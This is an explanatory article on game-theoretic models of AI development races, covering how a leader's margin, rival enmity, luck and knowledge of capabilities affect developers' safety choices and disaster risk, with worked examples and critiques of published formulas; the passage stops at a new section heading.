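# Leads and knowledge of rivals' capabilities in AI development races

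## Background: what a lead is and what rivals can know about each other

In an AI development race, several developers, which may be companies or states, each try to be the first to build a powerful AI system. One developer may lead another by some months, and either can save time by skipping tests or by moving staff from safety work to the next model. Does a larger lead make the race safer, and does it help or hurt if each developer knows how far along the other is?

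A developer far ahead can finish its tests and still win the race, but one far behind may decide that its only chance of winning is to take a gamble. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close.

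The lead, written Δ, is the difference in capability between the first-placed developer and the second. People usually state it in months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). But when progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger difference in capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every domain. AI covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. A three-month lead therefore represents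 less than a tenth of the distance at the start of the period and about half of it at the end.

How useful a lead is depends on what the leader wants to do with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of such races, defines one unit of capability as the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. A leader more than one unit ahead can therefore take every precaution and still beat a rival that takes none. Others treat a lead as time the leader can spend on safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that.

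### The trade-off between safety and speed

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a developer that can put resources into performance, which raises its chance of winning, or into safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In AI, these resources are largely compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In Gan's model, labs divide all their resources among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Labs going at full speed put half into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

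If a lab in Gan's scenario cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the lab's stock of compute keeps growing. A developer with a five-month lead could therefore slow down this much and still finish before a rival running at full speed, but one with a three-month lead could not. Delay also adds risk, since each extra month at a given capability is another month of exposure to a system that may already be dangerous. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the added time.

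In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that a race to the bottom on safety, driven by commercial rivalry, is "very real", but argues that a company can also start a "Race to the Top", because other developers copy safety practices that attract recruits and customers. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei is an interested party, but his account does suggest that how much speed developers give up for safety depends partly on what customers and employees reward.

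### Why a shared disaster does not stop the race

A risk is shared if the disaster harms every competitor, whoever caused it. A small example shows why developers may not be careful even when they all stand to lose everything.

Two equally capable developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. Otherwise, the fast one wins. A careful winner's AI is safe, but a fast winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0.5 (an enmity, e, of 0.5), and a disaster at 0. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

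| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A fast** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.75 by being careful and 0.80 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0.40 by being careful and 0.60 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both going fast is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Each then gets 0.60 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent, whereas if both were careful, each would get 0.75 and the risk would be zero. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such an equilibrium gradually, each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

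A races even though it counts the disaster as a loss of everything, partly because slowing down would not remove the danger, since a fast B would win and bring the same 20 percent risk. A also ignores the harm that its speed does to B. Gan calls this second part the hazard externality, because each lab bears only its share of the hazard it adds, and tries to measure it against the incentive to win the prize. Gan adds up the monthly rates of danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 at racing speed. One more month of delay would lower it by 0.083. Labs that cared only about earlier profits and their own share of the hazard would accept that month for a reduction of 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to account for the difference. This finding is weaker than it looks, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed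 speed.

A race between states also need not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents it as one that drives safety down to a bare minimum, because defeat by a rival is immediate while misalignment lies in the future. But the paper defines a state's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This leaves out the harm from a misalignment disaster, so we can't use it to work out how large the risk would have to be before restraint became the better choice.

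In the example above, the threshold is a 25 percent risk of disaster. If the disaster risk of a fast winner rises from 20 to 30 percent, A's payoff from racing against a careful B drops to 0.70, below the 0.75 it gets from staying careful. Both being careful is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is both being fast, since against a fast B, A gets 0.35 from being careful and about 0.53 from being fast. A and B now face a coordination problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model: when risk is high relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The paper cites an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were sure to join. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an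 enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In the 20 percent game, A would go fast even if it could see exactly what B was doing, but in the 30 percent game, A's choice depends on what it believes B is doing.

A private risk, by contrast, falls only on the developer that takes it. In the two-player game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which comes from earlier work by Domingos and Han, unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing its whole payoff, while its competitor loses nothing. *To regulate or not* (2019) has a milder version, in which outsiders may discover that a team cut corners and refuse its products, leaving the market to the careful teams. A developer can then benefit in part from a rival's recklessness. If the 20 percent risk in the table were private, and a careful A took the prize whenever a fast B failed, A's payoff in that cell would rise from 0.40 to 0.60.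 Findings from private-risk games should therefore be applied with caution to disasters that hit everyone.

### Four things a developer may not know

"Knowing where the rival stands" covers several different things, and a developer can know one of them while ignorant of the rest.

A developer may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but had little idea how hard the problem was or which route would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from luck. A developer may know well how good it is and still lose because a weaker rival happened to find the answer first.

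**The rival's capability** is what most people mean by the state of the race. Misjudging it can start a race as well as speed one up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. In AI, a company's released product is an imperfect guide to its capability because it may have a stronger model internally. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a firm's internal capability becomes visible in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and find that a longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain.

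**The rival's current conduct** is whether it is racing, slowing down or stopped. Benchmark scores don't show this, because a rival can be racing while far behind or stopped while ahead. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post's author still believes something moved, because the company's stock-market prospectus had also reported a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The detection delay is the time between a change in a rival's conduct and its discovery by others.

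Finally, there are **the rival's intentions**, meaning how much it fears a disaster and how it would respond if others held back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh treat this as trust, the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a type that never stops. A visible pause shows that the rival has stopped for now, but not whether it means to wait for the others or to resume once they have slowed down.

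Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from these differences. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities raises the danger when each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues for transparency, but its firms can see each other's progress and respond by slowing down or speeding up. Both conclusions can be right. An inspection regime that let developers confirm each other's pauses without disclosing how good their models are would avoid the danger of revealing capabilities and still provide some of the benefit of transparency.

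### Equilibrium when each side has private information

Nash equilibrium as defined above assumes that the players know the payoffs they face. A developer that knows its own capability but not its rival's has to choose against the range of rivals it might be facing. Its strategy is then a rule, such as "drop the tests if my capability is below this level". In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each developer's rule gives it the highest expected payoff against the other's rule, averaged over the capabilities the rival might have.

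The 20 percent game can show this. Suppose B knows its own position, but A knows only that B is either level with it or too far behind to win. If B is level, it will go fast, because that is its better choice whatever A does, and going fast too raises A's payoff by 0.20. If B is far behind, A would win anyway, so going fast adds needless risk and lowers A's payoff by 0.20. A will therefore go fast, cutting its tests, if it thinks B is more likely to be level than far behind.

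If there is a 70 percent chance that B is level, and A can't see B's position, A goes fast in every case and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If A could see B's position, it would be careful in the 30 percent of cases where B is far behind, and the chance of disaster would fall to 14 percent. If the chance that B is level is only 30 percent, A stays careful when it can't see B's position. The risk is then 6 percent with or without the knowledge, because a level B goes fast and wins if A is careful, and A goes fast alongside it if A knows. Knowing the rival's position never raises the risk here because the game has only two speeds and two possible rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where precautions and capabilities vary by degrees, knowledge mostly does harm.

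*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out which equilibrium concept applies to each of the three information cases. Nash equilibrium applies where teams know nobody's capability or everybody's, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium applies where each team knows only its own. Models of races that unfold over time add a further condition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, neither firm can gain by deviating from its plan at any point the race could reach, including points that would not arise if both firms followed their plans. This rules out threats that a firm would not want to carry out if it had to act on them.

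### What each kind of evidence can establish

Gan's 18-month period is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, labs in the model never choose the assumed level of research, however strong the contest. The useful results of such models are the direction of each factor's effect and the conditions under which that direction changes.

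Experiments test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the race was stylised, and participants did not face the conditions that a company's board or a government would.

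History and developers' current conduct show how people act when the stakes are real, but they offer no comparison case. Even a long record can be hard to interpret. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether arms races lead to war as mixed, with early studies finding a positive correlation and later ones finding it only for some kinds of race. The record for AI is short and comes largely from the developers themselves. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but nobody can observe what the company would have done over the same period with twice the lead or no lead.

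## The first model: how safety depends on the lead and on what teams know

Armstrong and colleagues circulated their model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

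A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. A team that wins with safety level s can therefore expect a payoff of s, and a team that loses to it can expect (1 − e)s. The difference, es, is what a team gains by winning instead of losing at the same level of safety.

As before, one unit of capability equals the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. If that advantage is six months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. The weight of capability, µ, is measured on the same scale. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest possible one by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. If µ is 4, dropping every precaution can make up at most a quarter of the widest possible gap.

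### No team knows any capability

Teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, are all in the same position. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we check whether one team would gain by cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, because the team now also wins when its strongest rival is ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is the added risk ε, which matters to the team only if it would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

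s = µ/(en).

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster. If µ is at least en, no team benefits from cutting safety, even from s = 1, so every team takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level accordingly. The team wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A weak team will seldom win, so the extra risk from cutting safety seldom affects it. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly endangers the benefits it already expects from winning.

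There is one complication. Stronger teams take more precautions, which brings their scores closer to those of weaker teams. A small cut therefore overtakes more rivals than it would if everyone had the same safety level. Writing s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, a team is content with its choice when

es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x.

The left side is the gain from a small cut and the right side is the cost, after dividing both by the factors they share. A rule in which safety is proportional to capability solves the equation:

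s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

With two teams and e = 1, the rule is s = x/2, capped at 1 as in the other cases. A team with a capability of 0.5 takes a quarter of the possible precautions, and a team with a capability of 2 or more takes them all. The strongest team still has the highest score, so it always wins, and the disaster risk depends only on its capability.

### Every team knows every capability

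If all capabilities are public, the leader knows its exact lead over the second team. It then has to work out how careful it can be without provoking that team to undercut it.

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The laggard is Δ behind, so to win it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ.
2. If it does so, its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
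4. Undercutting therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as es being greater than Δ.

The highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to undercut is therefore

s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just below 0.4. Winning that way is worth more to the laggard than the 0.3 it gets from losing. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it already gets 0.2 from losing, so it has no reason to take the added risk. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time.

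Under this rule, risk falls steadily as the lead grows, until Δ reaches e. A larger lead does not reduce risk further, because the leader is already taking every precaution. In the example where dropping every precaution saves six months, a leader needs a six-month lead to be fully safe if its rival considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), but only three months if e is 0.5. If two teams know they are exactly level, neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. Each would prefer almost any other outcome, but a team that added precautions on its own would lose to a rival taking none.

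### How information changes the average risk

To compare the three cases, Armstrong and colleagues average the disaster risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. With public information, for instance, the average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is at most e. The table gives the results of their formulas for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
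|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information can cause harm. Their abstract says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Their results support a narrower claim. Going from no information to private or public information never lowers the average risk, but going from private to public information can raise or lower it.

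In the row with e = 1 and µ = 4, a team with private information takes risks only if its own capability is below 2. Since the stronger team wins, a risky winner requires both teams to be below 2, which happens in a quarter of races. With public information, a risky winner requires only that the two teams be within 1 of each other, which happens in 44 percent of races. As µ grows, the risk with public information becomes a larger multiple of the risk with private information. The chance that one team falls below a given level is proportional to 1/µ, so the chance that all n teams do is proportional to 1/µⁿ. The chance that the second team is close to the first shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. If µ doubles to 8, the risk with private information falls by three quarters, to about 2 percent, while the risk with public information falls by about half, to 12 percent.

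When µ is 4, the average lead is 1.33, which is more than enough for full safety at e = 1. But a lead of 3 makes the AI no safer than a lead of 1, so races with large leads do not offset those in which the lead is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent.

When µ is low, private information loses its advantage because every team is weak. In the row where both µ and e are 0.5, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.33 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. Lowering enmity also raises safety proportionally more when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level under the public rule, Δ/e, as long as the level stays below the cap, but raises it by only a third under the private rule for two teams. Comparing the formulas shows that public information is safer than private whenever e is below 1 and µ is no greater than e. At e = 0.5, it remains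 safer until µ reaches about 1.7.

These are averages, and a single race can have the opposite result. Suppose e and µ are both 1 and the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 and the risk is 55 percent. If they are public, the leader knows it is 0.8 ahead and the risk is 20 percent. If the weaker team's capability is 0.8 instead, the risk is still 55 percent with private information but 90 percent with public information. At these values of e and µ, disclosure makes exactly half of all possible races safer and the other half more dangerous, leaving the average risk unchanged.

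If teams knew that a regulator disclosed capabilities only when the gap was large, they would take its silence as a sign that the race was close. The policy would therefore fail to combine the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy.

### Secrecy, trust and the level of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more about their capabilities when µ and e are low, and keep them secret when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. The table suggests that this harm could outweigh the benefit of secrecy. With µ at 2 and e at 0.5, keeping capabilities private lowers the risk from 23 to 19 percent. But if secrecy made the teams suspicious enough of each other to raise e to 1, the risk would be 33 percent.

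In the model, reducing enmity either increases safety or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues propose doing this by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* develops a more specific measure, in which every developer promises to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, and the losers get something they value more than a rival's profits, so developers have less at stake in who wins.

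Suppose that the developers pledge half the prize, and that each regards the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the pledge reduces the effective enmity to about 0.31, which raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.51, because the lower risk outweighs what it loses by donating.

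A leader whose lead is already large enough for full safety gets no such benefit and would only give up profits. This suggests that the pledge is easiest to agree on before anyone knows who is far ahead, or when the leading developers are close. But the paper's main finding is that firms often have more reason to join once they know each other's capabilities, because they can then choose a pledge just large enough to make the leader fully safe. In either case, the pledge has to be enforceable against a winner that may have become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, a problem the paper acknowledges.

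### More competitors

In the model, adding teams raises the risk for a different reason in each information case. The next table compares two teams with five at an enmity of 0.5, using the same formulas.

| Weight of capability (µ) | No information: 2 teams | 5 teams | Private: 2 teams | 5 teams | Public: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
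| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

If nobody knows any capability, each of five teams has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so the risk it adds by cutting safety usually does not materialise. But the advantage it gets from a small cut is as large as before. If capabilities are public, adding teams shrinks the average lead, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. With µ at 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

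With private information, adding teams has two opposing effects on safety. Each team takes fewer precautions at a given capability because it has more rivals to beat. At an enmity of 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to take every precaution against one rival, and a capability of 3 against four. But the best of five teams is also likely to be more capable than the best of two, and more capable teams take more precautions. The first effect is larger when µ is below about 3.8, so adding teams raises the risk of disaster there and lowers it at higher µ. At a µ of 6, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

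Despite this reversal, Armstrong and colleagues generally advise encouraging teams to merge. They say splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow be made to forget each other's capabilities.

The model isn't well suited to judging mergers, however. It draws each team's capability separately from the same range and treats a merged team as no stronger than any other. In reality, a merger would combine staff and computing power. If two laggards merged, they might close the gap to the leader, and if the leader took over its nearest rival, its lead might grow. Both mergers would reduce the number of teams by one, but under the rule s = Δ/e the first would make the race more dangerous and the second would make it safer.

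*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to a model of mergers because it holds the industry's total resources fixed. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

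Both models therefore suggest that a more crowded race is usually more dangerous, but for different reasons. In the public case of the older model, additional competitors raise the risk by narrowing the lead. In the newer model, they raise it by changing how firms spend, even though the industry as a whole has no more to spend.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The older model cannot produce this result because its worst possible payoff is a disaster, which it sets at zero, and it includes no outcome in which nobody builds the AI. It can show how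 dangerous a race is but not whether the teams would be better off without one.

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then invest in both safety and speed. A cap on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three developers less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That policy rests on a theoretical model, and adopting it would be a large step without evidence of what the critical number is.

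### What the results depend on

Armstrong and colleagues were cautious about the model. The abstract of the 2016 version presents it as useful if its results "persist in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's assumptions directly affect its results about leads and information.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a leader that follows the rule s = Δ/e cannot lose to a lucky rival. Very small differences are also decisive, which is why two nearly equal teams cut their safety almost to nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the highest score always wins, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. If so, the original model probably overstates the danger of a close race, because it lets the smallest advantage decide the winner.

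**Teams choose once, and at the same time.** Fudenberg and Koh therefore class the model as a static game, unlike their own. Even with a single choice each, the order matters. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5. If the teams choose simultaneously, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader instead commits first, visibly and irrevocably, to taking every precaution, the laggard can win with a safety level just below 0.9, and does. The risk falls to about 10 percent. The original leader loses the race, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45, because it values a fairly safe victory by its rival more than a very dangerous victory of its own.

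Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise count commitment devices among the policies that can help. As UChicago Harris describes their result, if a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down in response, and all the firms can end up better off. In this case the rival has to know the leader's conduct, because if it doubted the commitment, it would have reason to cut its own safety again. The benefit also disappears if e is 1, since the leader then gets nothing from a rival's success.

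Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, so a losing team's precautions don't directly affect the risk. As a result, there are several equilibria when e is below 1, and the rule s = Δ/e gives only the highest safety level that the leader can maintain in any of them. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the laggard drops every precaution, the leader has to lower its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay in front. The laggard can't cut any further, and the leader would lose if it became more careful. Neither can gain by changing its choice, so this is also an equilibrium, with a disaster risk of 80 percent instead of 60.

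Whether public or private information is safer can depend on which of these equilibria occurs. When µ and e are both 0.5, the average risk with private information is 78 percent. With public information, it is 67 percent in the safest equilibrium and 83 percent in the most dangerous one. Public information is therefore safer here only if a laggard that expects to lose still takes some precautions.

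In a real race, a losing developer might still finish its AI. The model rules this out by assuming the first AI will be so powerful that nothing built later matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks, lets the laggard use the technology too. It finds that the laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. If neither condition holds, a large lead may provide less safety than the rule s = Δ/e implies. If a laggard released an AI with a safety level of 0.5 after losing, the chance of disaster would be at least 50 percent, however careful the leader had been.

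The safest case in both tables requires that teams not know their own capability. It is hard to see how a policy could keep them from knowing, since a company that has trained a model can test it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* predicts that information about capabilities will become more available as a race goes on. For developers that already know their own capability, the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and the race model gives no general answer about which is safer.

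The share of the danger that comes from self-knowledge varies with µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent when each team learns its own capability, and by only another 8 percentage points when they also learn each other's. Secrecy between the teams could prevent only the 8-point increase. When µ is 4, learning their own capabilities adds 8 points and learning each other's adds 15.

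The model assumes that teams' capabilities are independent. Private information is safer than public information at high µ because it is unlikely that every team is weak at once. But teams may be weak for a shared reason, such as the problem being harder than anyone thought. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about the problem's difficulty when they explain why a team might not know its own capability. If one team's weakness makes the others' more likely, the chance that all are weak no longer has to shrink as fast as 1/µⁿ, and secrecy may protect less than the formulas suggest. Shared methods and suppliers could also keep the leading teams closer together than independent draws would, which would make public information more dangerous.

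## What changes when luck also decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the first model but let the weaker performer sometimes win. They limit the race to two competitors, which they describe as states building a powerful military technology, though the same equations can describe companies.

### How a lead becomes a chance of winning

A team's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, which the first model calls its score. The chance that team i beats team j is

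P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely the better performer wins. If m is 0, each team has an even chance whatever its performance. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the first model. In a two-team race, a team whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2, and 98 percent if m is 20.

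The unit of capability is the time a team saves by dropping every precaution, so we need to know that time to convert m into months. If it is six months, a team whose performance is one month ahead wins 58 percent of the time when m is 2, 73 percent when m is 6 and 97 percent when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck because researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas in new ways, and can't tell beforehand which combinations will work. They expect m to be low when a technology requires a search through many possible ideas, and high when it is a new version of something that already exists.

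### Why luck makes teams more careful

Suppose two teams know that they are exactly level. In the first model, neither takes any precautions. With luck, we can find their safety level s by checking again whether a team would gain from a small cut, ε. At even odds, the cut raises the team's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is mesε/4. The cost is the added risk ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. The two are equal when

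s = 2/(em).

At an enmity of 0.5, evenly matched teams choose a safety level of 0.2 if m is 20 and 0.8 if m is 5. If m is 4 or less, they take every precaution.

The same method works for unequal teams, but the equations must then be solved numerically. The table uses the earlier race with a known lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
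|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

Luck reduces what a team gains by cutting safety, so both teams become more careful. It also lets the laggard, the less careful of the two, win more often. The first effect usually changes the risk much more than the second. But when m is 20, the laggard wins a fifth of the races, which makes the risk slightly higher than in a race without luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations with public information, where risk rises sharply with m at first, then falls a little once m is above 20.

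### Does publishing capabilities make the race safer?

Publishing capabilities can reveal a narrow gap between teams or a wide one. With an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 10, if two teams learn that they are level, each chooses a safety level of only 0.22, and the risk of disaster is 78 percent. If they learn that they are a full unit apart, the laggard has little to gain from racing, the leader takes nearly every precaution, and the risk is about 9 percent. Whether publication helps on average depends on how often each case occurs and on what the teams would have done without the information.

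Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They reason that when m falls, teams that know they are level quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer secures victory, while teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

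They also conclude that it is never riskier for teams to know no capabilities at all than for each to know its own. With no information, both teams choose

s = µ/(2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1.

Here F(x) is the chance that a team with capability x beats a randomly drawn rival that takes the same precautions, so the expression in square brackets is the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest. It equals 1 in a race without luck, which gives the first model's µ/(2e). More luck reduces this advantage, which raises safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the paper, adds that a race with no information is also at least as safe as one with public information, but supports this with plotted examples instead of a full proof.

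The paper's formula for private information fails a simple check, which makes the comparison between private and public information less reliable. If µ is close to zero, both teams have practically the same capability and know it, so the three information cases are the same game and should have the same solution. At an enmity of 1, the solutions for no information and public information both give a safety level of 2/m, but the formula for private information gives about 1.39/m.

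The proof in the draft suggests why. It treats the rival's safety level as depending on the rival's capability plus its luck, but no team knows its luck when it chooses its safety level. The next table therefore has two columns for the private case, one using the published formula and one from solving the game numerically, with each team choosing its best safety level given only its own capability. All figures are disaster risks for the paper's main example.

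| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | about 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.45 | about 0.38 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The public figures for m = 4 and m = 7, and the private ones from the published formula, come from Emery and colleagues. The draft lists an enmity of 0.2 beside them, but this appears to be a misprint. Solving the public case at m = 4 reproduces the figure only with an enmity of about 0.9.

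Even on the published figures, the difference is modest. Public information is 5 percentage points safer at an m of 4 and 2.5 points riskier at an m of 7. With no luck, the difference disappears, because at an enmity of 0.9 the first model's private and public cases happen to tie when µ is almost exactly 1.44. When we solve the private case directly, private information is safer by 8 or 9 points at both values of m, so the order does not reverse at 6.

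Luck is therefore not a reason to publish capabilities in this example. Publishing them may still be safer in other races, as it is in the first model when µ and e are both low.

The paper also states when public information is riskier in a race without luck, and this condition seems to contain an error. The journal's online-first text prints it as µ > ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e), and so does the draft. For µ of at least 1 + e, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams give a square instead of a cube:

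µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is about 1.67 with the square and about 2.42 with the cube. The square is correct, because public information in the first model is already riskier at a µ of 2, which is above the first threshold but below the second. The final journal issue may have corrected the error, so it is worth checking before quoting the condition.

These problems matter for policy because Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend making capabilities public while decisiveness is low, as in early research or a new field, and keeping them secret in a race's final stages. This would be hard to do even if the comparison held, since rivals that have learned each other's capabilities will not forget them when the race becomes more decisive. Another of the paper's suggestions, which does not depend on the comparison, is that states could use technology sharing or payments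 to identify laggards with little chance of winning and give them a reason not to race.

### When the loser's AI can also cause a disaster

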